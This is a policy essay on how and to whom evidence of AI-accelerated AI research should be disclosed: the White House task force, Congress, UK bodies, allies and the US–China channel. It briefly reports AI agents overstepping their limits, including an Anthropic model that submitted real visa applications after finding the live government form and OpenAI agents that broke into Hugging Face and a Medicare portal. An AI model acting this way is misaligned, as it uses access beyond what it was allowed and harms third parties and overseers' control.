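On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI executives agreed to the White House Accord, a voluntary set of principles that Trump calls "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that companies promised to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Neither promise requires a company to tell the president that its research has sped up.

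Five days later, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

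A warning to the Force therefore has a short route to the president, but it is less likely to reach an expert reader. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) describes a career in corporate law, financial regulation and federal prosecution, and notes that he is not an AI researcher. Michael's Pentagon office works on research and engineering, but none of the named members runs CAISI or its parent, the Commerce Department.

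The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the Force should also review existing ways of reporting AI breaches, hacks and other incidents. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) says the Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120 days. The report would be due in mid-February 2027. If AI progress is running at 1.9 times its earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, those 120 days contain about 228 days of progress at the old pace.

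At the meeting, the Force commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The automation of AI research might fit under the last. Michael took charge of a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules.

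The Force focuses on incidents because of its first case. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The Force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

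Federal guidance published on 16 October has the same focus. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, the last three of which concern reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. (CAISI, which helped produce the guidance, appears there under a new name, CAISSI.) The practices cover near-misses as well as incidents in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that break their operator's controls. They would not cover agents that double the pace of research on their operator's instructions, however serious the consequences.

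Clayton also told an interviewer that he wanted something broader, a candid dialogue with companies "so that each step we make, the government is informed", without holding developers back. An acceleration warning would fit that description well. But he said this in an interview, and a company could follow all the published practices and still say nothing about the speed of its research.

The Justice Department's announcement of its own AI task force on 5 November may make some holders more cautious. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's practical effect is not yet clear. Still, a company whose warning includes evidence of its own mistakes will want to know whether the Super Intelligence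 Force would share that evidence with prosecutors.

### How Britain differs

UK AISI, Britain's technical body, has a clearer line to a senior politician because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose secretary of state sits in the cabinet and answers questions in Parliament. But the prime minister has much less power over the companies, since most frontier developers are American. A prime minister who heard first could strengthen domestic defences and raise the matter with Washington, but could not order most developers to slow down.

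Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets ministers make emergency regulations without waiting for a new law, but the regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Faster AI research probably would not meet the Act's definition of an emergency, which requires a threat of serious damage. But letting the executive act first and requiring it to explain itself within days would address much of the worry about secrecy.

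### When the leader disbelieves the warning or welcomes it

So far we have assumed a leader who takes the warning seriously and wants to reduce the danger. Hindustan Times reports that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns about loss of control. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A holder in the US must therefore plan for a leader who may ignore an acceleration warning or treat it as good news.

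Let *p* be the chance that the leader uses a head start to reduce the danger, and *G* the resulting benefit. Let *q* be the chance that the leader uses it to speed up AI or silence the holder, and *L* the resulting loss. Let *D* be the harm from the time everyone else loses while they wait. As a rough test, telling the leader first is worthwhile only if *pG* is greater than *qL* + *D*. The table uses invented numbers, with *G* and *L* both 10 and *D* equal to 1.

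| Leader | *p* | *q* | Expected benefit (*pG*) | Expected cost (*qL* + *D*) | Tell first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the warning seriously | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Disbelieves it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Wants the acceleration | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | No |

Telling the head of government first mainly wastes time if they don't believe the warning. A leader who wants the acceleration could use the head start to do harm, for example by subsidizing the research or starting a secret state project that concentrates power in a few hands. In both cases, whoever is giving the warning can still tell the leader, but should tell others at the same time or earlier.

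Within weeks of Trump dismissing the wider risks, his officials set up the Force and demanded immediate incident reports. They were responding to specific events, one involving a government website. This suggests that a sceptical administration is more likely to act on a narrow warning with a concrete request, such as help protecting a particular model from theft, than on a general claim that AI research is getting out of hand.

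A leader who welcomes the news is harder to deal with, because more convincing proof of a speed-up makes the lead look more valuable. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, a company called OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed about a model that is speeding up the company's research, and officials take most interest in the model's use in cyberwarfare. The public learns how dangerous a later model is only months afterwards, through a leak to a newspaper. The story isn't evidence that real officials would behave this way, but the players in Two Moonshots who worried most about China also wanted to go faster.

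A holder of the evidence who cannot predict how the leader will respond could tell the leader's office that legislators will receive the same summary in 48 hours. A cooperative leader would then have two days to secure models and call other governments, and if the leader does nothing, only those two days are lost. This offers much less protection against a leader willing to use the two days to classify the evidence.

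## Telling legislators and intelligence committees

A company that gives the White House a 48-hour head start still has to decide whom in Congress to warn next. Legislators move slowly, but they can do things a president cannot do alone, such as passing a lasting law, funding CAISI, and ordering companies and officials to testify. They can also find out whether a president has ignored or concealed a warning. But they have to be told about it first, and the established channels for giving them secrets cover what governments do, not what companies do.

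### How secrets reach Congress

The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The president does not need the committees' approval for these activities.

Stricter rules cover covert action, in which the US government tries to influence conditions abroad while hiding its role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally has to report the finding to both committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president can limit notification to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, the Senate majority and minority leaders, and the chair and senior minority-party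 member of each intelligence committee.

Under section 3093 of the U.S. Code, the president must still tell the other committee members that a limited notification has taken place and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days, the president must either show them the finding or give the eight leaders written reasons for continuing to withhold it. The president must also record which members learned of the finding and on what date.

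For very sensitive intelligence-gathering, agencies by custom sometimes brief an even smaller group, the Gang of Four, made up of the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) explains that these briefings are oral and that nobody takes notes. Some critics consider them unlawful because no statute provides for them.

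### Why AI companies can stay silent

All of these duties fall on the president and government agencies. A company's research is not an intelligence activity of the United States, so Anthropic or OpenAI could double the pace of its work without having to tell the intelligence committees.

Warning the executive branch does not necessarily change this. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so if a company told it about a speed-up, it would probably have no duty to tell the intelligence committees. It is less clear whether Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force and is also the director of national intelligence, would have to tell them. The law requires him to report intelligence activities, but a conversation with a company about its productivity may not count as one. If an agency began spying on foreign AI projects because of the warning, the committees would have a right to hear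 about the spying, though not necessarily about the evidence that prompted it.

An intelligence agency would have to notify Congress before setting up a controlled access program (a specially restricted intelligence program) to hold the evidence. The notice would go to the intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders.

FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House discussion draft from June 2026 that would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. Faster research is not an incident, but the draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and task it with monitoring AI progress, which might cover acceleration. The draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, which could endanger the reports that California already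 requires.

For now, any warning to Congress is voluntary unless a committee issues a subpoena, and a committee has to suspect something before it knows what to demand. A company might be tempted to copy limited notification by briefing only the eight leaders, but the legal safeguards wouldn't apply. The company wouldn't have to explain the restriction, tell the other members or reconsider after 180 days.

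Britain has a similar gap. The prime minister nominates the nine members of its Intelligence and Security Committee from both Houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee mainly examines the work of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from it, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports before Parliament sees them. Publication can also be slow. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, but Parliament did not receive it until July 2020, after a general election. UK AISI is part of the technology department, so a warning sent there would not automatically reach the committee. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can question that department, but it takes most of its evidence in public.

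### What informed oversight requires

A briefing is useful only if legislators can act on it. The table shows how the three requirements of informed oversight apply to an acceleration warning.

| Requirement | General test | For an acceleration warning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Do legislators get the evidence early, and in enough detail to question it? | The estimated speed-up, how the company measured it and how it could be wrong |
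| Expert help | Can they consult people who understand the evidence and do not work for whoever supplied it? | Staff or outside researchers who can interpret benchmark scores and internal data |
| Power to act | Can they change what happens next, including by telling others? | Authority to call witnesses, control money, draft a bill or publish a conclusion |

Three cases from outside AI illustrate what can go wrong.

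After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush's administration secretly intercepted, without warrants, international calls and emails of people in the United States with suspected links to al-Qaeda. It briefed only a small group of congressional leaders, including Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. On 17 July 2003, Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities", as CBS News reported after the programme became public in December 2005. Emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010) quotes his explanation that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that the security restrictions prevented him from consulting staff or counsel. James Risen, a journalist who helped to expose the programme, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according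 to an excerpt from his book that EFF, a digital rights group, published.

Rockefeller had some access but no expert help. He and Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, disagreed about whether he had the power to act. Roberts said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. He also denied that anything had prevented Rockefeller from acting on his concerns, the Washington Times (2005) reports. Rockefeller said in a statement, which the blog Progress Pond reposted, that the administration never gave the briefed members a chance to approve or disapprove the programme.

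Supporters of restricted briefings note that members can complain directly to the president or use the budget process to withhold money. But cutting a programme's budget takes votes, and Rockefeller could not tell the other senators what they would be voting on. He may have had more freedom than he thought, since the Congressional Research Service found no statute that stops committee leaders from sharing what they hear with other committee members. But he had no lawyer to consult, which made this hard for him to find out.

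A senator told privately that AI has nearly doubled the pace of a company's research would have the same difficulty. The senator would need someone to explain how uncertain the estimate is, and a company that stands to gain from the estimate should not be the only adviser.

Between 11 August and 6 September 2016, CIA director John Brennan briefed each member of the Gang of Eight separately on Russia's attempts to interfere in the presidential election, according to his later testimony. On 8 September, senior officials asked congressional leaders for a bipartisan public statement. Two Democrats who had received the briefings, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, publicly blamed Russian intelligence on 22 September. The four party leaders wrote to state election officials on 28 September but did not mention Russia. The administration publicly accused Russia on 7 October, 57 days after the first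 briefing and 32 days before the vote.

The head of the CIA explained the evidence to these leaders in person, but they had no agreed way to act on it. Briefing only a small group makes secrets easier to keep, but it also lets a few people block a joint response, and those who disagree with them have nobody else to persuade.

The third volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* covers the government's response. *Senate Intel Releases Bipartisan Report on Obama Admin Response* (2020), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, announced its publication on 6 February 2020, more than three years after the election. The committee concluded that the government was poorly prepared to respond, and that officials held back partly because they feared a public warning would damage confidence in the vote. It also found that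 limiting and delaying the flow of information had reduced the administration's options. Five Republican members went further in additional views, calling the administration "paralyzed", according to Vote Smart's *Rubio, Colleagues Criticize Response to Russian Interference in 2016 Election*.

Everyone knew that a warning after election day would be too late. Acceleration has no such deadline, so leaders who cannot agree could delay a decision for much longer.

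Richard Burr chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee when COVID-19 began to spread. On 7 February 2020, he co-wrote an article saying that the United States was better prepared than ever for threats of this kind. Six days later, he and his wife sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.7 million in 33 transactions. On 27 February, he told guests at a private lunch in Washington that the virus was spreading much more aggressively than anything in recent history. By late March, the US stock market had lost about a third of its value.

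Burr said that he had relied only on public news reports. FBI agents seized his phone in May, and he stepped aside as chairman. The Justice Department closed its inquiry in January 2021 and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed its own in January 2023, both without charging him. Nobody has established that he traded on a secret briefing, but he did reassure the public while giving a private audience a much more serious warning.

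The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that the ban on insider trading applies to members of Congress, and requires them to report most share trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days. Burr was one of three senators who voted against the Senate's version. The law is hard to enforce when secret and public information overlap, as they did in February 2020, because a member can say that the newspapers prompted the sale. The same overlap would occur in an acceleration case, since METR's estimate for Anthropic is already public. News of a much larger speed-up could move the share prices of Anthropic, Nvidia and many other companies. A holder who briefs legislators privately should therefore keep a dated list of everyone who attended, as presidents must for covert action findings. Publishing soon after the briefing also helps.

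### What Congress heard in 2026

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. Anews, citing Axios, reports that the sessions covered the new models' implications for cybersecurity, especially in critical infrastructure, and touched on a White House memo alleging that China was copying American models on an industrial scale. In another briefing, a demonstration of models with their safeguards disabled alarmed the members who saw it. Demonstrations work well for dangerous capabilities because anyone can watch a model explain how to build a bomb. A doubling in the pace of research can't be demonstrated this way, so a legislator would have to judge it from graphs.

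Later meetings left even less of a public record. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* that Warner's spokesperson would not reveal the agenda. Senator Bernie Sanders then arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the speakers as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The one-hour programme had no speakers from the leading AI companies.

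The clearest warning to Congress about acceleration itself was public. On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research. He put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked for much more transparency and for the share of the two companies' computing power used for AI R&D to be cut from roughly half to, for example, 10%. He also suggested checking whether companies that promised to slow down were doing so by seeing whether their progress towards automating research visibly slowed.

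Kokotajlo's testimony offered a forecast and an argument but no company secrets, and senators needed data held by the companies to check it. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on its premises. Congress had a public warning about acceleration but not the internal evidence, and the companies' known classified briefings were on another subject.

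Legislators are also short of expert help. Congress closed its advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls for Congress to rebuild that capacity. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to write the rules (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). A lack of expertise is a better reason to hire experts than to leave the rules to the companies that would have to follow them.

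At a House roundtable in April, members asked about chatbots and government data, fake pornography, military AI and energy use, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). One representative asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", and another asked how districts could attract AI firms. A warning about research speed would easily be overlooked in such a meeting unless it were the only item on the agenda.

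### Closed sessions or open hearings

Closed sessions let a company show legislators details that would help a competitor or a thief. They also let members admit that they do not understand something, and make it easier for them to change position without looking weak. These are good reasons for holding a closed session when the evidence is something like a new training technique.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argue that Congress has already tried secrecy and that it failed. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and other guests. Hickok and Rotenberg object that the press and the public could not assess the executives' claims, and that the Senate never released a full record. The resulting report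 emphasised funding and contained little about safeguards. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data failed despite bipartisan support. Hickok and Rotenberg believe open hearings would have helped the public understand why those bills mattered, and they want the next Senate leader to schedule a series early in 2027.

Their evidence that the closed doors caused the failure is weak. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and Hickok herself had testified at an open House hearing in March 2023, which did not produce a law either. Their argument that closed meetings make claims harder to check is stronger. An executive who exaggerates in a closed room faces no immediate challenge from rivals or independent researchers, who could dispute a public claim the same day.

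Formal proceedings give legislators some protection against false testimony, even in private. Lying to an authorised committee investigation is a federal crime, with or without an oath, but the same law may not cover an informal conversation in a senator's office. A holder who wants legislators to trust a private warning should therefore offer to repeat it to a committee investigation.

Hickok and Rotenberg cite the 9/11 Commission as proof that public hearings can work even on national security. The commission also interviewed more than 1,200 people, mostly in private, and read many classified documents. An inquiry into acceleration could follow the same pattern. A company would present its estimate, method and request in an open hearing, and explain the underlying research techniques in a closed session. Afterwards, the committee would publish a list of attendees and state whether the evidence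 from the closed session supported the company's public claim. This step is essential because the public would otherwise hear only the company's side.

Legislators can also make secret information public. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. A chamber can still punish a member who reveals secrets, and agencies may stop trusting that member. But the protection makes legislators a useful second audience when someone with the information fears that the executive will suppress a warning.

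### A joint select committee

Responsibility for AI in Congress is spread across many committees. Congress could consolidate it in a select committee, which is created for a particular subject, or a joint select committee, which includes members of both chambers. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a joint select committee specifically to deal with the danger of automated AI R&D, which the think tank considers serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Most of the senators who favour a new committee have given broader reasons. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján wants a bipartisan Senate panel to coordinate AI policy. John Hickenlooper told Senate leaders in November that a select committee would consolidate the discussion, and Chris Van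 Hollen supported a joint one because AI affects so many areas of life.

The main advantage of a new committee would be that people with a warning had a single place to send it, with staff who already know what a benchmark index is. But creating the committee would not by itself require companies to report to it, so it would need subpoena power or a new law to get data they would rather keep private. If it could hold hearings but not draft bills, it would still depend on the older committees to act on what it learned.

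Congress has a precedent for an AI committee in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which operated from 1946 to 1977. It could send bills to both chambers, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Its members and staff built up expertise over many years, but critics complained that it had become a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it. An AI committee that relied on companies for briefings and technical advice could develop the same problem, which is a reason to give it independent experts and rotate its members.

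The main obstacle to a select committee on AI is the existing committees that would lose influence. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, as saying that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". It also reports that two incoming committee chairs, the Democrat Ron Wyden and the independent Bernie Sanders, did not commit themselves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel in the House. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, had not taken a position on the idea. Earlier working groups also give little reason to expect quick results, since they produced proposals and road maps but no laws, according to Hindustan Times'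 *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

A company with evidence in December 2026 should not wait for this committee. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the current Republican chairs will soon lose the power to call hearings. The company can write on the same day to the chair and the senior minority member of each relevant committee, since many of them will swap roles. The Senate and House commerce committees can draft rules for developers, and the intelligence committees have staff with security clearances who can ask about theft and foreign projects. The company should keep the letter short, leave out anything that would help a competitor, and request one specific step, such as a hearing at which METR and CAISI both testify. It should also list every recipient in the letter, so that no member can later claim to have been the only one who knew.

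## Telling allied and rival governments

The company in that example has written only to Americans, although faster AI research would affect people everywhere. There are three separate reasons to tell another state about it:

1. The state is exposed to the harm and could use the time to protect itself.
2. It can help, for example by checking the evidence.
3. A slowdown would fail without its cooperation.

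These reasons point to different states.

| State | Exposed to the harm? | Able to help? | Needed for a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | A little, through its AI Safety Institute | Hardly, since it has no frontier developer |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, because UK AISI can test frontier models | Partly, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes, because ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips | Yes, if the slowdown relies on controlling chips |
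| China | Yes | Perhaps, by reporting what its own developers find | Yes, since it has the leading developers outside the United States |

Almost every state would be exposed, so exposure does little to narrow the list of governments to warn. Private letters to about 190 governments would probably leak within a day, so exposure is mostly a reason to tell the public, perhaps after giving embassies a few hours' notice. The exception is a state with a particular problem to deal with, such as one that hosts the data centre where the model runs.

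The few states that can help are mostly friendly, and they need technical detail. But a slowdown may also require a rival's cooperation. China matters far more to a slowdown than Australia does, even though an American official would find Australia much easier to trust. China would have less use for technical detail than for a credible account of what the United States proposes to do and what it wants in return.

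Who should send the warning depends on which government is receiving it. An American company can write directly to UK AISI, but an employee who gave trade secrets to a foreign government could face prosecution under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A private warning to China should therefore normally come from the US government. A company that wants the Chinese government to know its conclusion can publish it.

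### What AI safety institutes tell each other

Governments could warn allies through the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes rules for what the UK AISI and the US AISI (since renamed CAISI) should tell the others. These two institutes have the most to share because frontier developers are in their jurisdictions.

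For any information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it might include a company's sensitive proprietary information and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

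| Tier | What falls in it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | They help institutes agree on standards and avoid duplicated work, at little risk |
| "Gray Area" | Early safety research; detailed evaluation methods; test results shared after a model's release; risk estimates and capability forecasts | They are useful, but a leaked method could help someone draw out dangerous capabilities, and a leaked forecast could make a model more tempting to steal |
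| "High Trust" | Test results shared before release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other trade secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | A leak could help rivals or thieves, and companies might stop cooperating with the institutes |

An acceleration warning contains material from all three tiers. A method for measuring the speed of research is an evaluation standard, which the institutes should share freely. The claim that research is going twice as fast and will soon go faster is partly a forecast, so it falls in the Gray Area. The supporting scores from unreleased models are High Trust information.

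Under this scheme, test results become easier to share once the developer releases the model, but results from a model the developer uses only internally could stay restricted for as long as they matter. An institute could partly avoid this by sharing its conclusion and confidence level with the network, but not the scores.

Thurnherr designed the tiers around the interests of the British and American institutes. Sharing counts as beneficial if it builds consensus, trust or capacity, and the main drawbacks are leaks and the loss of companies' goodwill. Another country's need for a warning is not a separate criterion. Thurnherr accepts that goodwill may matter less if the institutes gain the power to make companies share information, and that the framework will need frequent changes.

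At the network's first meeting, members promised to share research findings, domestic test results and technical tools "as appropriate", a promise that does not oblige any of them to warn the others. Their published work since then has mostly stayed in the less sensitive tiers. Several institutes have jointly tested the same models to compare their methods, and the third of these exercises, in July 2025, covered AI agents. That December, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which fits this technical focus.

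The best-known examples of more sensitive sharing involve only Britain and the United States. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. A warning about an unreleased model would therefore be much more likely to pass between those two countries than to reach the whole network.

### How Australia and Germany heard about OpenAI's agents

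Two cases from 2026 show how slowly news can reach a foreign government. Both were incidents in which AI agents had done something to a particular website, not warnings about faster research.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs who knew about the breach, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

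| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent accessed the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
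| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency briefed advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | Gallagher's staff told the prime minister's office and other ministers; Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard |
| 24 September | The public heard from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who was in New York |

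OpenAI took at least 29 days to write after recording the breach, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Albanese saying the company had taken "way too long". He also objected to its use of a public mailbox. Australia belongs to the network of institutes, but its institute was among the last official bodies to find out.

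On 18 September, Gallagher's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The agency's security chief said he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A holder who privately warns a foreign government should expect the same request and decide beforehand how long a delay to accept. Otherwise one government could hold up the warning to everyone else while it prepares its announcement.

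Outside researchers made the German case public on 4 September. Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that in the spring OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 entries on DSE Wiki, a software developers' website based at the Technical University of Dresden. ETV Bharat's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks.

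On 7 September, a European Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The spokesperson did not disclose when it was sent, so it is unclear whether the Commission heard before the public did. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including developers based abroad, to report serious incidents. Faster research would count as a serious incident only if it had caused harm.

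In both cases it was at least obvious which country had an interest in knowing. With an acceleration warning, there is no hacked server to show whom to tell, and an email about research productivity could sit in a security inbox for much longer than 36 hours. Governments that want such warnings should name an official to receive them, and a holder should call that official to confirm that the message arrived.

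### Allies first and the public second before the invasion of Ukraine

In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States warned its allies privately and then told the public much of what it knew. President Joe Biden discussed the threat with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany at the G20 summit in Rome at the end of October 2021. In early November his secretary of state, Antony Blinken, warned Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO ambassadors in mid-November.

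The first detailed public disclosure came on 3 December, about five weeks after Rome, when the Washington Post reported that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January the US accused Russia of preparing a staged attack as a pretext for invasion, and Britain named a politician who it said was being considered by Moscow as a future leader of Ukraine. Blinken described the expected steps of the invasion to the UN Security Council on 17 February, a week before it began.

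Several allies remained sceptical throughout. French and German officials could see that Russia was massing troops, but many doubted that Vladimir Putin would order a full invasion. France's most senior general, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to put Russia off. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack started and had to leave by road. Memories of the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 made the warnings harder to believe. Zelensky complained that public talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy.

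Scholars generally conclude that the disclosures did not deter Putin but had other benefits. Huw Dylan of King's College London and Thomas Maguire of Leiden University, who studied the American and British use of intelligence, are among those who credit the disclosures with weakening Russia's pretexts and helping Western governments respond together. It is hard to say how much they contributed to that joint response, since the invasion would have united many of these governments anyway.

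The private phase gave allies time to plan sanctions while they argued about whether they would need them. This is a good reason to tell allies early about an acceleration, because they can prepare for a danger they still consider unlikely. Their doubts would probably take a similar form. A government might accept that a company's benchmark scores are rising faster and still doubt that AI is the cause or that the trend will continue.

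But acceleration warnings would be harder to verify than the American one, for two reasons. Commercial satellite companies published pictures of the Russian build-up, so anyone could check part of the American claim, whereas most evidence of acceleration is inside companies. The invasion also proved the American warning right within four months. Allies who doubt a warning about AI research could go on doubting it for years, and a sender who had exaggerated might never have to admit it.

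### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) describes both from the White House's fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that China confirmed them. An acceleration warning would fit the dialogue much better than the channel, because faster research is a risk but not an incident.

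There is little public evidence that the channel works yet. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined plans for exchanges on testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was operating. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments then set another round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had led the first in September.

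VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes American specialists on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected it to handle cases in which an AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country. He pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

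Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, included accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. This comes closest to acceleration but leaves out research that simply speeds up. If the two governments want to hear about acceleration, they need to put it on the agenda of the dialogue and agree on a measure, such as a doubling in the rate of improvement on benchmarks that both can run.

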